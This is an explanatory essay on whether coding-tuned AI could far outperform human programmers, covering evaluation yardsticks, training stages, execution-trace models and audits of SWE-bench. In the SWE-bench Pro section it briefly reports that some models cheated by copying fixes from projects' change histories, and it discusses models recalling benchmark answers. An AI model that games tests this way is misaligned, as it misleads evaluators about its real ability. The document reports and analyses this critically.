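# Whether an AI tuned for software engineering could surpass human programmers by a wide margin

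## The question, its yardsticks and how coding models are made

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do, building it, and keeping it useful for as long as people rely on it. Programmers first used large language models, AI systems that learn to write by predicting text, as autocomplete to finish a line they had begun. Companies have since turned these models into coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps.

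AI systems now beat the best human programmers at contest programming. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system outperformed all the human finalists in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that outscored the top human on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics problems. But people still decide what most software should do and whether it is good enough to release. Could a model tuned for software engineering far surpass the best human programmers at the whole job, or only at the part that a contest can score?

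### The parts of the job

The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, publishes SWEBOK, a guide to the generally accepted knowledge of software engineering. *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics* lists 18 knowledge areas. Coding is a subheading in one of them, between "Construction Languages" and "Construction Testing".

Software engineering starts with finding out what the people who will use or pay for the program want, settling the conflicts among them, and writing a specification, which states what the program must do in enough detail to check the program against it. Design fixes the components and how they fit together, and engineers then write the code. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right output, which somebody has to know. IEEE's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* covers this requirement under the heading "The Oracle Problem". Debugging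 traces a failure back to its cause. In review, another engineer reads a change before it is added to the code. Operation covers releasing the program, monitoring it and dealing with breakdowns; it became a separate knowledge area only in the current edition of SWEBOK. Maintenance covers all later work on the code as its users, the law and the surrounding software change.

Real teams repeat these activities many times, in no fixed order. Contest competitors, however, get a finished specification and an automatic score, and nobody has to maintain the winning entry. Outside contests, tests check only what somebody thought to write down.

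### Four ways to measure a lead

A wide margin means a lead that the best human programmers could not close with modest extra time or money. Whether an AI has such a lead depends on what the comparison holds fixed.

One can give both sides the same time and compare their best results, as contests do. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), for example, sets a single problem and one two-day timetable. But the choice of time limit partly determines the winner. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) notes that eight hours is enough for a competent professional to improve a score significantly on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with continuous scores. A machine that makes most of its progress in the first few minutes will look better against a person with two hours than against a person with eight. Equal-time scores also shrink a lead when the task has little headroom,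 meaning that the best human result is already close to the best possible one.

Another measure is how long people would need to match the machine's result. Przemysław Dębiak, who won AtCoder's heuristic division in 2025, guessed after the 2026 match that humans would need at least a few more days, but stressed to Understanding AI that the number was hard to predict. Such figures are usually guesses, because hardly anyone pays top programmers to carry on after a contest ends. If no person ever reaches the machine's result, the figure has no upper limit.

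Reliability asks what happens over repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task with probability p, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k; the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p at 0.8 and k at 5, those come to 99.97% and 33%. The first number matters if something can pick out the good attempt, as a contest judge can. The second matters to a firm that hands over five jobs and wants five working programs. (Independence flatters the model in the first case, since a model that misreads a task once will often misread it again.)

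The last two yardsticks are the speed and cost of producing a result of a given quality. The cost includes the wages of whoever has to check it.

An invented example shows how these yardsticks can give different results. A delivery firm wants a program to plan its van routes. In eight hours, a top programmer cuts total mileage by 10% and a machine cuts it by 11%. The machine's lead at equal time is small. But the easy reductions are gone, and the programmer would need two more weeks to find the last percentage point, so the lead in time to match is enormous. The machine is also 32 times faster at reaching the programmer's 10%, which takes it a quarter of an hour. The programmer is much more reliable. When the firm runs the machine ten times on similar jobs, the program silently leaves parcels behind in three of them, while the programmer makes a mistake of that kind once in twenty jobs. A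 run costs $60, against $800 for the programmer's day, but four hours of checking at $100 an hour bring the machine's cost to $460, which is still a saving but not a wide margin.

### Which humans?

The answer also depends heavily on which programmers the model is compared with. A model can beat the average working programmer and still lose to the best, and who is best depends on the kind of programming. The International Olympiad in Informatics is for secondary-school pupils. The AtCoder finalists are among the strongest contest programmers, but that doesn't make them the best at fixing a twenty-year-old payroll system.

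METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a figure called the "time horizon", which raises the same difficulty of choosing which humans to compare against. An AI has an R% time horizon of T if it succeeds on average R% of the time at tasks that take humans time T. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), observes that the people who set the times for METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who set the times for the shorter ones. He guesses that this makes little difference in practice.

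Teams also write most software. A team can assign database work to a database expert and security work to a security expert, and its members catch one another's errors, but they lose time to meetings and misunderstandings. A machine could therefore beat any single engineer through breadth alone and still lose to a dozen specialists. It could also match the specialists at every separate task but fail to combine the results.

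### Superhuman coder and automated coder

The forecasting literature contains two attempts to define a decisive lead precisely. Both come from people in or around the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress.

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI agent that can do the coding tasks involved in AI research, including those in any human researcher's area of expertise, on average 30 times faster than an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, regardless of how fast the agent types or "thinks". A company with 100 research engineers could therefore run 3,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

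Under this definition, the agents must beat the best engineer on speed and cost but only match that engineer on quality, so they need not produce anything the engineer could never have written. The definition covers reliability only through the words "on average". The forecasting model built on it uses time horizons to fill that gap, but estimates by its two authors show that the link between time horizons and the definition is loose. Lifland's median for the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was six weeks.

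The definition covers carrying out experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. It still includes more of the judgement in programming than one might expect. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives the example of optimising a kernel, a small program on which a larger computation spends much of its time. Somebody still has to choose the approach to try first, divide the work across a team of agents and assemble the pieces. This seems right, and it counts against reading "coding tasks" as mere typing, since agents that coordinate badly will not finish 30 times faster.

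The automated coder is a lower bar. As AI Futures Project defined it in December 2025, it can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. With 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, the project would move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

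The definition compares AI with a whole staff and requires roughly equal output in equal time under a cap on cost. Reliability counts only as far as failures slow the project down. The definition does not require a wide margin. A company with an automated coder could still do better by keeping its engineers and letting them use it, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project also conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to this milestone, or whether any finite one would. It now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. Uplift is closer to what the milestone is about, though harder to measure.

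Both definitions concern code inside AI companies, where engineers can often rerun an experiment and look at the resulting number. A hospital's records system is harder to test this way.

### How a coding model is made

The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) at each point in human-written text and code. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes pretraining as the stage at which a model picks up the statistical patterns of programming languages. The resulting base model continues documents, so if it is given a bug report, it may well produce another bug report instead of a fix.

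Many developers now insert another stage here, called continued pretraining or midtraining, which keeps the same objective but uses different training text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models with such a stage, which runs to hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of agents at work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a smaller version for a general-purpose model, with 65.4 billion tokens aimed at software engineering. The model's developers excluded the computer's output in the agent records from the training objective, so that the model learned to write commands without learning to predict that output.

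Supervised fine-tuning follows. The model trains on worked examples, each a request with a good response, and learns to answer requests instead of merely continuing the text. Developers tend to keep this stage short. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it sets the format of answers and tool calls and introduces some habits of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning that follows develops the capability. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* warns that very long fine-tuning can even reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

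In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks and an automatic check, such as a test suite, determines the reward. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) says the method is new because it uses fixed rules instead of a learned reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes one such system in unusual detail. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, samples a problem, lets the model attempt it several times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to do what the better attempts did.

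If two of eight attempts at a problem pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Some methods also divide these differences by the spread of the scores. Cursor's researchers dropped that step because it turns trivial differences in behaviour into large updates when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Equally correct attempts can still score differently because the reward also covers brevity, coding style and how the model communicates.

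A finished model only produces text, so it needs a program around it, called the harness, to act on that text. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, runs each command the model writes, and returns the output, repeating this until the model stops. Composer 2 can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search both the codebase and the web. When a job involves more text than the model can take in at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) adapts both the model and the harness during training. In its experiments, the agent kept the benefit of written guidance after the researchers removed the guidance, but it needed its evolved tools to maintain full performance. Reports that "a model" beat a programmer usually describe a model working with a harness.

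Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, either to reason for longer or to make more attempts. Ginsburg's GenCorrect method, for example, generates varied solutions, evaluates them and refines them in repeated rounds. This raises the cost of an answer without changing the model's weights, so any comparison with people needs a spending limit. For this reason, Lifland and Jurkovic added a condition to METR's time horizon that the AI finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a human.

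Developers can tune a model for software at any of these stages, so models can be more or less specialized. Composer 2 is a specialist model, meaning that its later training concentrates on programming, but Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, another developer's base model with about a trillion weights. Cursor gave it further pretraining on mostly code, a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks, and then reinforcement learning in the same harness its customers use. Beam is a more general model. Its developers trained one "agentic expert" on mathematics, web search and office work as well as programming, trained a separate expert for alignment, and combined the two by distillation, in which a single model learns to imitate its teachers. Ginsburg's contest models are the narrowest of these examples. Their specialist training used 22,000 selected competition problems, and for the larger of the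 two models it included supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

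## Perceiving code directly: an early proposal and its modern counterpart

Today's coding models learn to program largely by predicting text. Between 2000 and 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a different approach, which was to give an AI a sense for code comparable to sight. He thought an AI with such a sense might beat people at programming while remaining well behind them in general intelligence. If he was right, AI could surpass human programmers by a wide margin before it matches people in general intelligence.

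### The codic cortex

The proposal, from Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), starts from the observation that human brains evolved a great deal of tissue for vision but none for programming, because our ancestors needed to see but not to program. Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a painter who is blind and lacks a visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Such a painter could still make a picture by working out where each pixel should go, but the work would be slow and one mistake could spoil it. He thinks human programs are fragile for the same reason.

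*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a person reading a program that plays noughts and crosses. The reader works out what each line does, then what the lines do together, and finally how that amounts to a game. In all but very small programs, the reader loses track of these connections and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does.

A codic module would take in as much of the program at once as the machine's working memory allowed. It would detect low-level features first, then mid-level and high-level ones, much as vision builds objects out of edges. A low-level feature might be a line that follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that the address is valid. Recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, is a larger structure. Modularity, the division of a program into parts that work separately, is a very high-level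 feature.

The module, which Yudkowsky called a codic cortex, would perceive code but not write it or turn goals into designs. It could detect that a program was modular without aiming for modularity. Other parts of the AI would have to form concepts from what it detected and then imagine code to fit a purpose.

By 2002 Yudkowsky also had a method, based on colour vision, for choosing which features the module should detect. Natural light varies along three dimensions, and the human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, just enough for a lemon to look the same yellow at noon and at sunset. Three receptors cannot distinguish every natural surface, since surfaces vary along five to seven dimensions. He concluded that a sense exists to recognise the same thing under changed conditions. For code, that means recognising the same algorithm in different programs. A program can compute the Fibonacci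 sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, with a procedure that calls itself or with a loop that keeps a running pair. The two versions look quite different, but a good codic module would recognise them as the same piece of code. He did not expect it to work equally well on every possible program, just as human vision does not work on random pixels.

### Objections and replies

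The painter comparison is weaker than it looks, because painting depends heavily on practice and most people with excellent eyesight paint badly. Yudkowsky's own chess example also weakens the comparison. He wrote that Garry Kasparov had no chess cortex, only ordinary vision and very powerful concepts about what he saw on the board. He also denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a sense for chess. So a machine overtook the best human player when neither had the kind of sense Yudkowsky was proposing.

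Another objection is that code does not compress as images do. One patch of a white wall is much like the next, so a visual system can discard nearly all the detail and lose nothing that matters. In code, a single character can matter. This four-line Python function returns the first digit of a positive whole number by dropping the last digit until only one is left:

```
def first_digit(n):
    while n > 9:
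        n = n // 10
    return n
```

If someone changes the 9 to a 10, the function still returns 4 for 472, but it returns 10 for 10. A module that summarised both versions as "finds the first digit" would be wrong about the changed one, and the difference is visible only on close inspection. Programmers in the Underhanded C Contest exploit this difficulty, competing to write code that looks innocent but misbehaves.

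Defenders of the idea can reply that its purpose is to discard detail. A person who recognises a method for finding prime numbers can say what it is for and where to look when it breaks without remembering every line. This argument seems right for finding one's way around a large program, but it is less convincing for judging whether the program is correct.

Mathematics also limits what a module could do, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, and the same is true of many other properties programmers care about. But programmers mostly write code that other programmers can reason about, so a module could fail on contrived programs and still be useful on ordinary ones.

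The best argument for a large machine advantage here concerns implementation bugs, where code fails to do what its programmer meant. Many of these are avoidable in principle. Methods for proving that a program meets its specification have existed for decades, but they take people so long that it is usually faster to write the code, test it and repair it afterwards. A machine that could model code precisely with little effort could prove each piece as it went, and its lead over people in this kind of work might be very large. A proof only shows that the program matches the specification, though, so it would not catch mistakes in the specification itself.

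On design, Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* argues that people already get better at programming by inventing new ideas and languages, so that a few lines now do what once took a box of punched cards. Computers are much faster than people at detailed bookkeeping, but that advantage need not extend to inventing concepts or understanding the program's subject. The essay also calls programming "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as general intelligence itself, and gives this as a reason to doubt that a specialised module could far outperform the rest of a mind. Contest victories are now evidence against the broad version of that claim, but not against the part about understanding the problem.

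### Learning what code does

The nearest modern counterpart to the codic module is Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team. The team's paper, *CWM* (2025), argues that mastering code means knowing what it does when it runs as well as what it looks like. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables, the values a function is working with, at each line. They also recorded runs of contest solutions and of unit tests from more than 21,000 versions of real codebases. These records, together with logs of coding agents at work, made up 30% of the five trillion tokens used in midtraining.

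Yudkowsky had suggested something similar in 2000. He wrote that one way to build a perception of code would be to simulate each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones. Meta also generated some of its inputs randomly, and used another language model to produce the rest.

The record for `first_digit(472)` would look roughly like this, without the special markers that Meta's format puts between entries. Two dots mean a value has not changed.

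| Local variables before the line | Line that runs |
|---|---|
| n: 472 | `def first_digit(n):` |
| n: .. | `while n > 9:` |
| n: .. | `n = n // 10` |
| n: 47 | `while n > 9:` |
| n: .. | `n = n // 10` |
| n: 4 | `while n > 9:` |
| n: .. | `return n` |

The record ends with the returned value, 4. During training the model gets the program's text and learns to predict both columns. The format omits global variables and effects outside the program, such as a change to a file. Each record also covers only one input, and on 472 the faulty version of the function, with 10 in place of 9, goes through the same values.

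To measure the effect of the records, Meta's researchers trained four smaller models, each with eight billion weights, on different mixtures of data. They tested the models on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions for which a model must predict the output from the input, or find an input that gives a stated output. They also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from public codebases, where a model's changes must pass the project's tests.

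| Midtraining data | Output prediction | Input prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three special datasets | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution records | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus logs of agents at work | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

The execution records raised output prediction scores by 29 points but did not improve repairs. More examples of code changes and of agents fixing bugs did improve them. This suggests that a model can become much better at working out what code does without becoming better at changing it. However, these were small models without any reinforcement learning, and a larger model might still learn to use the skill during that later stage of training.

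The agent logs also teach a model to predict what a computer will do. Code World Model learned to predict some of the computer's replies to the agent's commands, while the developers of Nemotron 3.5 left those replies out of their training objective. Learning to predict the replies may be part of why the logs helped, but the comparison cannot separate that effect from the benefit of training on examples of bugs being fixed.

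On CruxEval, the finished 32-billion-weight model predicted the program's state at each step exactly about 97% of the time. Yet it predicted final outputs more accurately when it reasoned in ordinary language (94.3%) than when it wrote out the full record (87.7%). Before reinforcement learning, ordinary language had been the less accurate method, at 83.3% against 87.3%. Practice at solving problems therefore raised the general skill past the specialised one, roughly as one would expect from the objection about acquired skill. The specialised format used fewer tokens, averaging 497 against 1,164. The training data also included 75 million execution records rewritten in plain language, which may have helped the model reason in ordinary language.

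Higher-level features were harder. When asked how a program's running time grows with the size of its input, the model answered correctly on every variant for only 41.3% of problems. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size, did so for 39.0%.

### Where the predictions fail

Rahmani (2026) found in *Debugging Code World Models* that many of the model's failures involve strings, pieces of text that a program handles as data. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the wrong ones, excluding records that ran out of space.

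To isolate the cause, he chained simple operations. With numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, the model got every chain of five operations right, though he tried only ten chains of each kind. With strings, accuracy fell from 75% for two operations to 25% for five. Errors on individual string operations don't explain such low accuracy. The model got those right 95.3% of the time on their own, so if errors simply accumulated, it would get about 79% of five-operation chains right.

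Rahmani blames the way language models split text into tokens. The two characters "-." form one token by themselves, but inside "a-.-.b" they merge with their neighbours into different tokens. When the program has to split the text at "-.", the model cannot find that token in its input. In 2002, Yudkowsky recommended that the lowest layer of an artificial sense receive accurate information about its environment. Tokens don't meet that standard, because the same characters can be encoded differently depending on what is next to them.

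Long programs cause a separate problem. Rahmani gave the model programs that shuffle the values of five variables for up to 128 steps. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, and GPT-5's also fell as the programs grew longer. But the model usually updated the variables correctly. Its typical mistake was to write down a next line that was not in the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, accuracy at 128 steps was 90%. This resembles the human weakness that Yudkowsky described, since the model also loses its place in the code.

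The number of tokens the model can handle at once, about 131,000, also limits how many steps it can trace. Each step on CruxEval takes about 23 tokens, so a full record cannot go much beyond 5,700 steps. An ordinary computer runs that many steps in a fraction of a second without mistakes. Predicting execution is therefore useful mainly where running the code is impossible or inconvenient, or where the prediction helps the model reason about code it has not yet written.

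### Finding faults and writing programs

Reading code well should help with finding defects. Meta's researchers tested whether Code World Model could detect one kind of defect, programs that never stop, using 230 short programs, half of which ran forever. The model judged about 94% of them correctly when it reasoned before answering. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because no general procedure can determine whether every program stops, so the result supports the view that such limits matter less for the programs people actually write. However, Qwen3-32B scored the same, so the result is not evidence that Code World Model's special training helped.

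They also warn against applying the figure to real software, where hundreds or thousands of loops may stop for each one that never does. Suppose a model is right 94% of the time about both kinds of loop, and a codebase has 1,000 sound loops and one faulty one. The model would probably catch the faulty loop, but it would also raise about 60 false alarms that a person or tool would have to check. Accuracy on short programs, half of them faulty, is weak evidence of how a model would do on code that experts have reviewed for years.

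Meta's team offers a few early examples in which predicting execution led to new code. They gave the model assertions, statements of what a function must return for particular inputs, but left out the function. The model predicted the lines that a suitable function would run, and those lines became the function. Going from what a program should do to code that does it is close to the step that Yudkowsky left to the rest of the AI. But people had already decided what the function should return. Predicting every step of `first_digit` perfectly would show that it returns −472 when given −472, though not whether its users wanted that, a 4 or an error message.

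## Learning from human code and reliance on familiar patterns

Code World Model was trained partly on records of programs running, but coding models learn mostly from code that people wrote. The argument against a wide margin that a model trained to imitate programmers should at best program as well as they do is mathematically valid, but it relies on an assumption that often fails in practice.

### The imitation ceiling

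Pretraining lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. For a file of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, this average is the loss L:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where the sum runs over every position t from 1 to T

Suppose the model is predicting the code of the function from the previous section that returns a number's first digit. After `while n >`, it gives a probability of 0.6 to 9, which is correct, and 0.25 to 10, which is a bug. If the file contains 9, this token adds 0.51 to the sum (using natural logarithms). If the programmer mistakenly wrote 10, it adds 1.39. The model therefore scores worse when it fails to predict a mistake, and the formula does not depend on whether the program works.

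A model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. If programmers write 9 in 60% of cases, 10 in 25% and 8 in 15%, a perfect imitator makes the same mistakes at the same rates.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved the general point. They imagined k experts who each answer an equal share of the questions, and a model with unlimited data. The ideal imitator's answers are then an equal mixture of the experts' answers, so its expected score is the average of theirs:

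R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it, so this imitator never beats the best expert.

### Averaging out mistakes

The proof assumes that the model picks its answers at random, using the probabilities it has learned. Developers can change this with a setting called the temperature, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the chance of the correct 9 rises from 60% to 81%, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. If every programmer in the example errs 40% of the time, the model at these lower temperatures is more accurate than any of them.

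Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. It also lets a model pool what different people know. Suppose five specialists each know one of five equally common subjects perfectly, and guess at random among ten options on questions about the other four. Each specialist is right 28% of the time. On any question, an equal mixture of their answers gives the right option a probability of 28% and each of the nine wrong ones 8%. A model that samples from the mixture is right 28% of the time, the same as a single specialist, but a model that always picks the most likely option is right every time.

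The researchers tested the idea on chess. They trained small models, with 50 million weights each, to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess, and they capped the rating of the players in each model's training data. The data did not include images of the board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, to establish its rating. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the models were avoiding blunders that individual players make.

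The model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the moves in its training games varied less. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes many random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. Averaging players' moves helps only if they already choose the best move more often than any other.

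A model can average away a programming mistake that few people make, such as writing 10 for 9. But if most published versions of the first-digit function ignore negative numbers, the most likely version will ignore them too. The theory also assumes that the test resembles the training data, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show a model finding solutions that no human expert could devise. Averaging could put a model above most programmers, and above any single one in breadth, but it gives little reason to expect a model far above the best specialist in that specialist's own field.

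However, the ceiling applies to quality, not speed. Published code often takes weeks of testing and revision, and a model that learns from the finished version may produce something like it in minutes. Even a perfect imitator could therefore surpass human programmers by a wide margin on time and cost.

### What "relying on patterns" can mean

Critics often say that coding models rely on patterns, which can mean at least three things. Suppose a shop's checkout program sometimes charges a penny too much. A model might reproduce the exact fix because its training data included both the shop's code and the later correction. It might recombine known techniques, fixing a bug absent from its training data by applying two general facts: sums of money are prone to rounding errors, and programmers avoid these by counting in whole pence. Or it might depend on surface form, and fix the bug when the function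 is called `total_price` but fail if it is renamed `blue_heron`.

A correct fix looks the same in all three cases. An experimenter can separate them by changing the problem and watching the score:

| If success depends on | Renaming things in an old public problem | Switching to new problems of equal difficulty | Renaming things in the new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Lower score | Lower score | No further change |
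| Recombination | No change | No change | No change |
| Surface form | Lower score | Little change, if they look familiar | Lower score |

A model that recombines techniques should fail mainly on problems that need a technique or scientific knowledge missing from its training data. A model that supplies a detail it could not have worked out from the material it was given provides direct evidence of recall. Real models presumably both recombine and recall to some degree. AI success on newly written contest problems shows that recall is not the whole explanation, but recall could account for much more of AI success at fixing bugs in well-known public software.

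### SWE-bench

The most influential test of bug fixing is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 public Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each problem began as an "issue", usually a user's report of a bug, which a programmer later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes every one of a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, while others check that everything else still works.

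The best model in the 2023 tests solved 1.96% of the problems. Many of the problems turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each problem. It published 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on this smaller set was 80.9%. The figures come from different sets of problems, so they exaggerate the improvement somewhat, but it was still very large.

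Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could surpass human programmers by a wide margin. A programmer has already solved every problem in the benchmark, and the tests check only whether the model can solve it too, which in effect leaves the model no way to outperform the human solution except in speed and cost.

There is also a good deal of evidence that models recall code from their training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which models saw only the text of an issue and had to name the file that contained the bug. The best models were right up to 76% of the time. This suggests recall but doesn't prove it, because an issue often mentions the feature that went wrong, and anyone who knows the project well could guess which file contains it. Knowing how the web framework Django arranges its files, for example, is useful for any bug in Django, including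 new ones.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models remembered the particular problem. They revealed each issue piece by piece, again without the code, and human experts checked whether the model gave details it had not yet been shown. For every model tested, there was clear evidence of this in more than 65% of the problems. In more than 18%, the model recalled actual content from the fix or its tests.

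OpenAI found something similar in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the audit that led it to abandon the benchmark. One problem's hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not specified in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which was correct. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the old code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's description and fix when given little more than an identification number. OpenAI published these as examples and did not say how common they were.

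### The audits of the tests

The same audit found that many of the problems were still unfair. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. The reviews found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not in the issue. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the bug using any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library together, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.

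59.4% of 138 is 82, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is faulty. A model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, as would an excellent human engineer. The best models were already close to that figure in February 2026. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, about 6% of the set. Nobody can tell from the total score how far the gains from recalling answers offset the losses from faulty tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

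OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. In its February audit, OpenAI had found fewer signs of recall on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A process that combined AI agents with a researcher's judgement found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

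By these numbers, models were passing some of the broken tasks. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, at least 14 points must have. Weak tests probably account for part of this, since the engineers considered them the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Some models also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

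Models have still improved since 2023, from fixing almost no real bugs to fixing a great many. But a score of 80% on either benchmark is poor evidence of how a model would do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet, and worse evidence of how it compares with a strong engineer.

### Altering familiar problems

Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment very close to the one in the table above. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs did. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code around each bug in a different style. In Django, a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They then ran each project's tests on the disguised version to confirm that the old features still worked and the bug was still there.

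| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Increase in actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of recall, which may be why its score fell furthest. Renaming caused most of the decline, lowering the other three models' scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points on its own, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. In the two models whose actions the researchers categorised, more than 80% of the additional actions were spent exploring the project, including moving between folders, searching, reading files and running code to see how it behaved. On one Django problem, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

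The disguise might make the problems harder for anybody. The name `QuerySet` indicates that the class holds the results of a database query, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting, so a human engineer would also lose time. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues newer than the model, in both original and disguised form. It solved 19 (17.27%) in each form and needed only 8% more actions on the disguised version.

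Read against the table, this suggests recall on the old problems rather than a general dependence on surface form. The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one small model, and if the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as before, it would have solved 14 or 15 issues instead of 19. Chance could account for a difference of that size. The low score on new issues also doesn't show how much recall contributed to the old 46.8%, because the new issues may be harder.

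*BenchChecker* (2026) gives some idea of what models can do without recall. Of 61 bugs that models fixed, 49 needed changes to only one file, and 35 came with a specific description of how to trigger the fault. Of 25 bugs that models failed to fix and had apparently not seen solutions to, 15 involved several files, and none came with a hint about the solution. This is roughly what one would expect if models recombine standard repairs. They would do well once they knew where to apply a repair, and worse when finding the place required understanding how the whole project fits together.

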